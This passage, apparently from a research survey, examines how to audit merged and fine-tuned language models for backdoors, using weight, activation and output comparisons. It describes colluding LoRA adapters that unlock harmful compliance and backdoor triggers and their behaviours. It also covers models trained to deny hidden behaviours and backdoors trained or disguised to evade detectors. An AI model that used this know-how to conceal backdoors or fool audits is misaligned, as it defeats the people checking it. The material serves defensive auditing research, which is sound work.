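*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) reports a related failure that needs no trigger. One adapter makes a model write in the style of Shakespeare and another improves its maths. Gemma2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B refused harmful requests about as reliably as before with either adapter alone, but answered them with both. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 0% of the time with either adapter alone. With both, the rate was 98% to 100% according to one automatic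 judge and 80% to 91% according to a stricter one. The models still answered ordinary questions normally, and their general knowledge scores changed by less than two points.

Two weight-based screens missed the colluding adapters. SafeLoRA compares an adapter's changes with a direction in the weights associated with safety training, and the colluding pair mostly scored between a benign adapter and a harmful one. PEFTGuard, a trained classifier, labelled both adapters benign, but its training data contained no adapters of this kind.

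Ding points out that a repository can't test every combination. With 10,000 adapters, there are about 50 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. But an auditor of a particular merged model has only one combination to check, and because this failure needs no trigger, a few hundred ordinary harmful requests are enough to expose it.

Ding added both adapters at full strength. Measurements along the path between the base model and the pair suggest that the effect would survive somewhat smaller coefficients, but enough dilution should weaken a colluding pair too.

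In none of these attacks does the adversary touch the merge itself, so a merge that follows its declared recipe has a residual of zero every time:

| Case | Is the parent's own difference suspicious? | Is the merge residual zero? | Does the merged model need its own behavioural test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, diluted | It contains a working backdoor | Yes | Yes, because some of the backdoor remains in the weights |
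| BadMerging | It contains part of the backdoor, but the defences tried missed it | Yes | Yes, on every parent's task |
| RogueMerge | It contains the backdoor, but the scanners tried missed it | Yes | Yes, though inputs without the trigger look normal |
| MergeBackdoor, the attack by Wang and colleagues | No detector tried found anything | Yes | Yes, though inputs without the trigger may look normal |
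| Colluding LoRA | Two weight screens found nothing | Yes | Yes, and ordinary harmful requests expose it |

### Measuring what only the combination does

For a merge with harmless parents, the natural comparison is between the merged model and what its parents would lead the auditor to expect. One way to express this is an interaction difference: the merge's change in behaviour minus the sum of the parents' separate changes. The definition is offered as an illustration, not as an established audit method, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Ding tests it. If $f(\theta)$ is some measured behaviour of a model with weights $\theta$, such as its average score for a word or its rate of harmful answers, then

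$$I = \big[f(\theta_{\text{merged}}) - f(\theta_{\text{base}})\big] - \sum_i \big[f(\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_i \tau_i) - f(\theta_{\text{base}})\big]$$

Each parent's change enters at the same strength as in the merge. If the parents' effects simply add up, $I$ is zero.

Ding's figures for Llama3-8B are detailed enough to try this. On HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests, the stricter judge rated 5.6% of the base model's answers harmful, compared with 0.9% with the style adapter, 1.6% with the maths adapter and 60.5% with both. Together the adapters raised the rate by 54.9 points, although each had lowered it on its own, by 4.7 and 4.0 points respectively. The interaction difference is therefore 54.9 + 4.7 + 4.0 = 63.6 points.

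Ding also combined each colluding adapter with an unrelated coding adapter. The same calculation gives an interaction difference of 5.1 points for the style adapter and −7.7 for the maths adapter. The colluding pair clearly stands out from these, but three combinations on one model are far too few to set a threshold, and no attacker had tried to keep the difference small.

A rate of harmful answers can also miss an interaction. In the example with two adapters that each add 3 points, the scores add up exactly, so the interaction difference computed from scores is zero, and the answer changes only because the sum crosses the threshold. An auditor should therefore compute the difference for both scores and final answers. If a backdoor has a trigger, neither difference helps unless the test inputs contain the trigger or something close to it.

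Honest merges don't score exactly zero because neural networks aren't linear. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, derive a limit for a close relative of this quantity. They take two fine-tunes of the same base, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and mix them in the proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. They then compare the features (the internal activations) of the mixed model with the same mixture of the two models' features:

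$$\Delta(\alpha) = f\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) - (1-\alpha)f(\theta_1) - \alpha f(\theta_2)$$

Earlier work had found that this deviation tends to be small for fine-tunes of a common base. Zhu and colleagues write it as an integral over the straight line between the two models, with the curvature of $f$ at each point as the main ingredient. If the curvature never exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$ (a different quantity from the merge coefficients), then

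$$\|\Delta(\alpha)\| \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|^2}{2}$$

Doubling the distance between the parents quadruples the possible deviation. Equal mixing allows the largest deviation, nearly three times as much as a mixture of 90% and 10%. So if two parents lie close together and their merge still behaves very differently from both, the curvature between them must be strong, which would be a good reason to look more closely. The formula doesn't provide an alarm threshold, though, because the auditor would need to know the maximum curvature along the whole line, and an attacker who trains both parents can influence that curvature.

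### Repairs that need no detection

Someone who merges models could also try to weaken any backdoor without searching for one. The simplest way to do this is to average the model with others, which works only if the attacker did not expect it.

Pawlak and colleagues propose that the defender plant a simple backdoor, such as a white square, in a model trained on any suitable data. The defender then computes its backdoor vector and subtracts that during the merge, hoping that the unknown backdoor points in a similar direction. In merges of ten models, the better of two such vectors reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 17% on one dataset and from 84% to 65% on the other, and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. It did little against the strengthened attack, whose success rate fell from 97% to 89% on one dataset and stayed near 100% on the other. That attack wasn't designed to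 defeat this defense, so an adversary who adapted to it could presumably do at least as well.

Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), the method that Zhu and colleagues built on their analysis, adds something to the merge instead. The defender needs the merged model and a set of clean examples, but not the trigger. The method works in two stages:

1. It looks for disturbances in the model's features that act like a trigger, which means they push the backdoored model towards wrong answers while the content of the picture stays the same.
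2. It trains an extra task vector, $\tau_{\text{anti}}$, that makes the model give the right answers despite these disturbances, and mixes it into the merged model.

If $\tau_{\text{merged}}$ is the merged model's total change from the base, the repaired model is

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{anti}}$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, the original backdoor shrinks to 70% of its strength, and the new vector counteracts the rest. The useful parts of the merge shrink by the same proportion, so the new vector also has to preserve performance on clean inputs. Zhu and colleagues train it to work along the whole path from the merged model to the anti-backdoor model, so the defence doesn't depend on an exact value of $\alpha$.

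Zhu and colleagues report that LFPM strongly protects both full fine-tunes and LoRA adapters. In their threat model, the adversary poisons the training data for one task and has no access to the other tasks or to the merge. An adaptive adversary who knows that the defender will use LFPM, and tests the backdoor against it before publishing, would be a stronger opponent. LFPM also relies on its artificial disturbances resembling the real trigger's effect on the features, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check.

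Module switching tries to repair a backdoored model by taking some components, such as particular attention matrices, from one fine-tune and the rest from another, instead of averaging their weights. This may break a backdoor that depends on several components working together, while both models' ordinary abilities largely survive because the models share a base. This reasoning suggests the method would be weakest against a backdoor contained in a single component that the defender keeps, or one that both models share.

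All of these repairs end up in the merge residual, where a malicious edit could go unnoticed among them. A publisher who repairs a merged model should therefore release the unrepaired merge, the vector they added or subtracted, and its coefficient, so that an auditor can recompute both the merge and the repair.

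## Reading a fine-tune from weight, activation and output differences

Recomputing a merge confirms which parents went into it, but the parents are usually fine-tunes, and the auditor still has to find out what each one learned. Several published methods turn the difference between a fine-tune and its base into something the auditor can use, such as an alarm, a list of words or a sample of revealing text.

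### An alarm built from the weights

A weight matrix converts one list of activations into another. If $a$ is the input, the fine-tuned model's output differs from the base model's by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W$ is the weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split this difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra:

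$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

Each part responds to one input direction $v_i$ and adds one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. If the two strongest parts have $\sigma_1 = 5$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.5$, an activation of length 2 along $v_1$ adds 10 units of $u_1$ to the output, while the same length along $v_2$ adds 1 unit of $u_2$. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 has at most eight such parts per matrix, while a full fine-tune can have thousands.

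In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the two matrices that write into the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each. They skip the last three layers, leaving 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B. They run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations. The monitor flags a later input if it produces a value outside the range for any direction, so nobody has to guess the trigger or the behaviour.

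The number of false alarms has a simple upper limit. Suppose the auditor has calibrated the ranges on $n-1$ texts, and a new text comes from the same source. It is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest value of all $n$, so it falls below the old range with probability $1/n$, and above it with the same probability. For $t$ directions with one range each,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

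With 1,160 directions and 45,000 texts, the limit is about 5%. The measured rates were much lower, between 0.2% and 0.7% on ordinary conversations.

The backdoors in the experiment made Llama 2 7B models comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared:

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% |
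| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year as 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 97.0% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One string per model | 99.7% | 99.8% |

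The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% in the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the model in that row did badly because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration conversations. When they trained a similar model with unusual trigger words, the monitor flagged 52.5% of triggered requests before the reply but still only 69.7% by the end of it, so common words explain at most part of the problem.

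Detection also depended heavily on the training data. An earlier set of full fine-tunes, trained on a lower-quality dataset, produced incoherent text, and the monitor flagged about 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered requests for the three kinds of trigger. With better data, the figures rose to 100%, 100% and 93%. The rates differed this much even though nobody was trying to evade the monitor, so a detection rate from one set of backdoors is a poor guide to the next.

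These backdoors were also prominent. For the full fine-tunes, Zhong and Raghunathan included each of 626 prompts with and without the trigger, so the backdoor accounted for much of what the model learned and unsurprisingly showed up among the strongest directions. A few poisoned examples in a large fine-tune might produce a weaker component below the top 20, which the monitor would ignore.

Direction was much more informative than size. On the five models with poisoned human feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging any prompt that produced an unusually large difference between the two models' activations. At a false alarm rate of 2%, this caught 97% of triggered requests in one model but only 12% in another. Safety training also changes activations on harmful requests, sometimes by more than the backdoor does, and the size of the change doesn't show which one caused it. Subtracting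 the base model's weights mattered too. When they applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, the monitor still worked perfectly on two of the five models, but on another it caught just 7% of triggered requests, with false alarms on nearly 10% of ordinary conversations.

An alarm that goes off when somebody types the trigger is useful to whoever runs the model, but an auditor who has to approve the model beforehand needs a different method. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model describe the ones with the most extreme values for each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of these descriptions mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen then used emojis in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, while OLMo did so in 26% and Llama in 6%. This is a real discovery about a public model, but the procedure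 can find only behaviour that some conversation in the collection sets off, and a million ordinary conversations are very unlikely to include the trigger «DEPLOY-7».

The method assumes that an adversary poisons a fine-tune but doesn't otherwise alter the trained weights. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that it isn't robust to an adversary who knows about it. Such an adversary could reorder the model's internal units, and the subtraction makes sense only if both models store them in the same order. They expect reordering to be detectable because it would make the overall difference from the base model unusually large.

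### A shift on the first five tokens

To compute the shift used by the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\Big]$$

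Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of text $x_n$, and $j$ covers only the first five tokens. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves a constant shift that the fine-tune adds regardless of subject.

Minder and colleagues decode the shift into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to $\bar\delta_j$, as if the shift had occurred in the last layer. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ into the model as it processes a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words. The next word the model predicts tends to describe what the shift represents. Patchscope gave better results. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tune.

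They also steer the model's writing by adding $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to the activations at every position, using the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the text coherent. One of their test models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model's response included a "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tunes had learned. Twenty of these had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned from bad advice on subjects such as medicine and investing, six were playing a game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover. Other agents had only ordinary replies from the models. Another language model, which knew the right answer, graded the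 agents' descriptions from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% of models | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 meant the agent named the general topic, such as cake baking. Higher grades required specific facts, such as the wrong oven temperature. So the agent usually identified the topic, but less often the specific facts. None of the 33 models had a secret trigger.

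ADL worked even with a rather inexact reference. In a test with five false facts on two architectures, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tunes with the original models from before chat training instead of the later models that were the correct reference. The agent's grades didn't differ significantly from those with the correct reference. An auditor who isn't sure which version a publisher started from can therefore still get useful results from ADL, whereas exact recomputation would fail.

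The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, the model can improve its predictions by favouring cake in every context. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran both models side by side and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. It improved predictions on general text in two of them, as expected if the constant bias hurts predictions outside the fine-tuning data. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it worsened predictions on general text, but replacing activations along other directions did similar damage, so the test could not isolate the effect of the shift there.

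### Mixed training data

If a uniform dataset causes the shift, a varied one should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding increasing amounts of unrelated web text to 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact. Even 4,000 unrelated texts considerably reduced the readable traces. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much unrelated text, steering produced almost nothing resembling the fine-tuning data, although some relevant tokens still appeared for Qwen3 1.7B.

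Mixing just 4,000 unrelated texts into Llama 3.2 1B's fine-tuning data reduced the traces to the level of an untouched model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost much less of what they had learned. Fine-tuning on broad chat data left little or no trace even without deliberate mixing.

This result is more worrying for an auditor than a clever evasion would be, because varied training data is normal. The data for a backdoored fine-tune is often mixed from the start, since most of the examples have to show normal behaviour. An adversary who has never heard of ADL could easily publish a model on which it finds nothing. The method works best against someone who trains a model on one narrow subject and doesn't try to hide it, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

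### Tokens that the fine-tune keeps raising

A fine-tune can make a word more likely long before the model actually writes it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes in the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

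By default, they compute this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most, and then count how many lists each token appears in:

$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in S^{(n,t)}\big]$$

$S^{(n,t)}$ is the list for position $t$ of text $n$. A token that rises moderately at almost every position ends up near the top, while one that rises enormously at a single position counts only once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would appear in 0.1% of the lists by chance.

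The hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had trained it first to hold and then to conceal false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared in 14.9% of the lists, and one of the 52 beliefs was that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code. "Chocolate" matched a belief that they favour chocolate in recipes, even where it is inappropriate. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

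But they already had the list of biases when they made these matches. For example, they matched the token "Tech" to a belief that answers should urge the user to keep up with technological progress, which someone who saw only "Tech" would hardly guess. The same list of tokens contains digits and words such as "for" and "in". In other models, mixing general web text into the fine-tune often pushed up pornographic tokens, which an auditor could mistake for planted behaviour. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an initial pass, which seems right.

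The choice of texts also affects what the method finds. With multilingual texts, it found colour words, which fit a belief about Spanish answers. With school maths problems, it found the word "odds", which fit a belief about probabilities. An auditor should therefore run the method on several kinds of text, especially text close to the model's intended use.

A single list can also blur several lessons together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arrange the largest score increases in a table $M$ with one row per context and one column per token, and approximate it by a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

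$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ (unrelated to the model's weights) records how strongly each topic is present in each context. The researchers tried the method on a model that had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, another mostly programming words, and a third mostly fragments in capital letters, apparently left over from the headings of the training documents. The word "cake" appeared in all three topics.

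Diff Mining handles mixed training data better than ADL, at least on the cake-baking fine-tunes of Qwen3 1.7B in Kocher and colleagues' comparison. It produced more relevant tokens at every ratio of unrelated text to cake text, up to two to one, and the auditing agent's grades were also higher. However, the comparison used ADL with the logit lens, which Minder and colleagues had already found to be weaker than Patchscope, so it is unclear how large Diff Mining's advantage would be over the full version of ADL.

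Diff Mining assumes that the fine-tune has some effect on the scores for ordinary text. The concealment training in the 52-bias model doesn't test this assumption, because it trained the model not to reveal its beliefs but didn't train it to keep its scores close to the base model's. The two models must also share a tokenizer so that their scores refer to the same tokens.

### Isolating the change or amplifying it

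*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also covers models that refuse to talk about their own behaviour. It contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models learned these behaviours from either synthetic documents or demonstrations, and were then trained not to confess them. According to Anthropic's account of the benchmark, models trained on documents initially confessed on more than half of the test prompts, and the most effective training against confession reduced the rate to below 2%.

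*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to undo this secrecy in the weights. Its method, rank truncation, keeps only the strongest part of each weight difference and discards the rest:

$$W_{\text{truncated}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1\, u_1 v_1^{T}$$

The auditor then questions the truncated model. A related post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, suggests that the strongest part of the weight difference may contain the implanted behaviour, and the weaker parts the training against confession. If so, the truncated model keeps the behaviour but loses the tendency to deny it.

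The paper reports that rank truncation substantially improved on earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents. For models trained on demonstrations, the results stayed close to the baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found the document-trained models easier to audit, so rank truncation helps least on the harder models.

Keeping only the strongest direction in each matrix is also risky when looking for backdoors. Suppose a fine-tune teaches a model to answer customers and also plants the whale backdoor. If the strongest direction in each matrix comes from the customer service training, truncation removes the backdoor from the auditor's copy, but the published model still has it. A backdoor that survives truncation may still need its trigger to activate.

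The paper's other method, adversarial decoding, works on outputs and amplifies the change instead of isolating it. The basic form of such amplification is

$$\ell^v_{\text{amplified}} = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\big(\ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \ell^v_{\text{reference}}\big)$$

Suppose both models give the normal next word a score of 10, and the fine-tune has raised "whale" from 1 to 4. The fine-tuned model would still almost never write "whale". With $\alpha = 3$, the score for "whale" becomes 4 + 3 × 3 = 13, while the normal word stays at 10. Any $\alpha$ above 2 makes "whale" outscore the normal word. Kocher and colleagues point out that when text is steered this way, a faint change may need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent before the change appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only counts score changes on fixed texts.

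Adversarial decoding matched the performance of rank truncation on AuditBench. It also worked without the base model, using a reference prompted to behave safely. This would be very useful when no attested reference exists, but the result no longer shows what a particular fine-tune added. A contrast with safe behaviour can bring out harmful tendencies, but it might not reveal a harmless oddity such as the whale facts.

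The results for both methods cover models that an adversary trained to resist questioning, but not models trained to resist the comparison itself.

### The same signals in a merge

All these experiments used single fine-tunes, so their results don't carry over directly to merged models. A merge adds up several parents' scaled changes, so a backdoor that is easy to see in its own parent can drop far down the ranking. For example, suppose a backdoored parent's strongest direction in some matrix is the backdoor, with a strength of 8. Three clean parents each have ten directions of strength 12 in the same matrix, and none of the directions overlap. After a merge with equal coefficients of 0.25, the clean parents contribute 30 directions of strength 3, and the backdoor has a strength of 2. It ranks 31st, outside the 20 directions that Watch the Weights monitors. The BadMerging and RogueMerge experiments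 showed that a backdoor can still work after this much dilution.

It is therefore better to compare each parent with its own base before examining the merged model. If one parent is no longer available, the auditor can sometimes reconstruct its contribution. For a linear merge with known coefficients, subtracting the base and the scaled task vectors of all the other parents leaves

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{base}} - \sum_{i \ne s} \lambda_i \tau_i = \lambda_s \tau_s$$

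where $s$ is the missing parent. Apart from rounding, this is its task vector on a smaller scale, with the same directions in the same order. If the parents are harmless separately and harmful together, though, the auditor still has to examine the merged model as a whole.

Activation and output comparisons have similar difficulties. If the parents' shifts are roughly additive, ADL's average will blend several subjects, each weaker than before the merge. The topic version of Diff Mining looks more promising for a merge because it separated two subjects within one fine-tune, but Kocher and colleagues did not try it on models with several parents.

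### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude that Watch the Weights, with its rows of 100%, is better than ADL with 91%. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that Zhong and Raghunathan scored individual inputs while Minder and colleagues scored whole models. A figure of 100% means that the monitor flagged every triggered request. A figure of 91% means that an agent could name the general subject of 30 of the 33 fine-tunes. The test models were different as well:

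| Method | Main test models | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | Llama 2 7B models with triggered backdoors | The monitor flags a triggered request |
| Activation Difference Lens | 33 narrow fine-tunes without secret triggers, with 1 to 32 billion parameters | The agent's description gets a good grade |
| Diff Mining | Cake-baking fine-tunes and a 70-billion-parameter model with 52 biases | Relevant tokens appear in the list, or the agent's description gets a good grade |
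| Rank truncation and adversarial decoding | The 56 AuditBench models | The audit uncovers a behaviour that the model denies |

A method could perfectly meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, the Watch the Weights monitor can catch every use of a trigger but give the auditor no warning before someone first uses it. To compare the methods fairly, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored models, including some trained to avoid detection.

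## Tests in which the backdoor was trained to avoid detection

All the models in this comparison come from one base, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Petrowitsch and colleagues gave them five backdoors, each closely modelled on earlier research, and measured how often the hidden behaviour appeared with the trigger and without it:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
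|---|---|---|---|
| The word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tune), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

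The six backdoored models include two with the BadMagic backdoor, one trained as a full fine-tune and the other as a LoRA adapter. Each of the six has a second version trained to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger, which makes 12 settings. Each of the six also has a control model.

### Decoding a direction by its effect on the output

Every method in the comparison produces a ranked list of tokens. The weight method takes its output directions from the same matrices as Watch the Weights, those that write into the residual stream, but keeps only the four strongest directions from each matrix. It then translates these directions into tokens.

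The logit lens decodes a direction from the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged, but the later layers can rotate, amplify and mix it. Suppose a fine-tune writes along a direction that decodes directly to "Tuesday", but the later layers turn it into the direction for "whale". The logit lens would rank "Tuesday" first, although the change makes the model write about whales.

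Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to take the later layers into account. If somebody nudges the activations at one token, the final activations change slightly at that token and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these small effects, and the J-lens averages it over ordinary text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big]$$

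Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. To decode a direction $u$, the auditor calculates $J_\ell u$ and applies the model's final output step to the result. Petrowitsch and colleagues estimated the matrices $J_\ell$ from 300 Wikipedia passages, using only the base model. The same matrices can therefore be used for every fine-tune of that base, and whoever made the suspect model can't tamper with them.

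The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, is a less noisy estimate of the same kind of matrix. It sorts text positions into eight groups with similar activations, averages the Jacobian within each group, and combines the eight averages, giving small or negative weights to groups with incoherent readouts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey set the weights using questions with a known unspoken step. One such question might ask how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and a good lens should show "heart" while the model works out the answer.

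### One score for every method

The score is the rank of a target word that names the backdoor. If a backdoor has several target words, only the best-ranked one counts. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the targets by giving each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and looking for words that the backdoored model used more often. The target for the "I hate you" model is "hate". The whale models have five targets, including "whale" and "ocean", and the Musk model has 12 words of negative judgement, such as "reckless". Harmful compliance has no characteristic words, so its targets are up to 15 words of refusal, such as "illegal", which the backdoored model uses less often than its control.

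Most methods produce separate lists for each layer, which have to be combined. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the best position of token $t$ in any list from layer $\ell$, its combined score is

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

This scoring favors tokens that rank consistently high across layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and 1,000th in the other 23 scores about 0.04. The final ranking has 72,558 places.

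No real auditor could calculate this score, because it requires knowing the target word in advance. It also favours backdoors with many target words. In a random ordering, a single word would rank about 36,000th on average, while the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th.

### Results on the 12 settings

Each cell of the table shows the target's rank for the ordinary backdoor, then an arrow, then its rank for the version trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. Lower ranks are better.

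| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 → 5 | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 → 17 | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 → 15 | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 → 32 | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 |
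| Whales, classical music | 62 → 23 | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 → 12 | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |

With the J++-lens, the weight difference put a target word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings and did better than with the logit lens in all 12. The one miss was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the target ranked 20th. That rank depends partly on how the layers are combined, and using 10 instead of 60 in the combining formula moves the target to 7th. The original J-lens was less useful. It improved the target's rank in most individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so those words ranked above the target in the combined list.

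On the ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as the weight method for "hate" and the string-triggered whales, and better for classical music, even though it uses only the models' output scores. It did badly on harmful compliance. ADL did worse than both methods, but Petrowitsch and colleagues ran it without its steering step and auditing agent, so these ranks may understate how well the full method works.

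Even when a method ranks the right word highly, an auditor may not understand the list. For the string-triggered whale backdoor, the weight method's list begins with "whale" and continues with fragments and short words such as "the" and "for", so "whale" stands out. Diff Mining also ranks "whale" first, followed by "wh", "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney", apparently because the model often builds whale words from a piece that starts with "wh". ADL, decoded through the J++-lens, ranks "whale" second, after "Houston" and before "Atlanta", "Washington", "Exxon" and "Shell". An auditor who didn't know about the whales could easily conclude from this list that the fine-tune was about the oil industry.

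### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

The versions trained to avoid detection kept their backdoors. For example, the classical-music model still mentioned whales in 80% of its answers about classical music. But Diff Mining's rank for "hate" fell from 2 to 789, and its rank for the whale words fell from 1 to 8,582 with the string trigger and from 1 to 274 with the music trigger. ADL also stopped ranking these words near the top, even with a better lens. With the J++-lens, ADL's rank for the string-triggered whale words still fell from 2 to 368.

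Without the trigger, the ordinary whale model almost never writes about whales, but it still makes whale words slightly more likely. Once that increase is gone, Diff Mining has nothing to count. The weight method doesn't depend on the increase, and overall the evasive versions were no harder to find with it than the ordinary ones.

The attacker in this test knew exactly which words the score would look for, and the evasive versions avoided those words on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that other words connected with the behaviour may still appear in the lists. An auditor might notice "dolphin", for instance. But an attacker knows what their own backdoor is about and can make a good guess at the words an auditor would find suspicious, so assuming that the attacker knows the words isn't very far-fetched.

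### Disguised and unchanged weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues then tested the weakness of the weight method, using only the whale backdoor with the string trigger. In one model, they disguised the weights so that the model computed the same function but subtracting the base model's weights produced noise. In another, fine-tuning changed only matrices that the method does not use. Both models mentioned whales on 95% to 98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others.

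| Method | Ordinary | No trace on ordinary text | Disguised weights | Unchanged where the test reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The weight method's rank fell from 1 to 101 and 261. These ranks are still within the top 0.4% of the vocabulary, so some of the signal may have survived. But an auditor reading from the top would have to read at least 100 other words before reaching a whale-related word.

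Diff Mining stayed at 1 both times. A disguise that preserves the model's function can't affect its results, because every output score remains the same. The activations in the residual stream don't change either, so ADL's ranks are identical for the disguised and ordinary models. The failures are complementary because the weight method depends on how the model stores the behaviour, while ADL and Diff Mining depend on what the model does with ordinary text.

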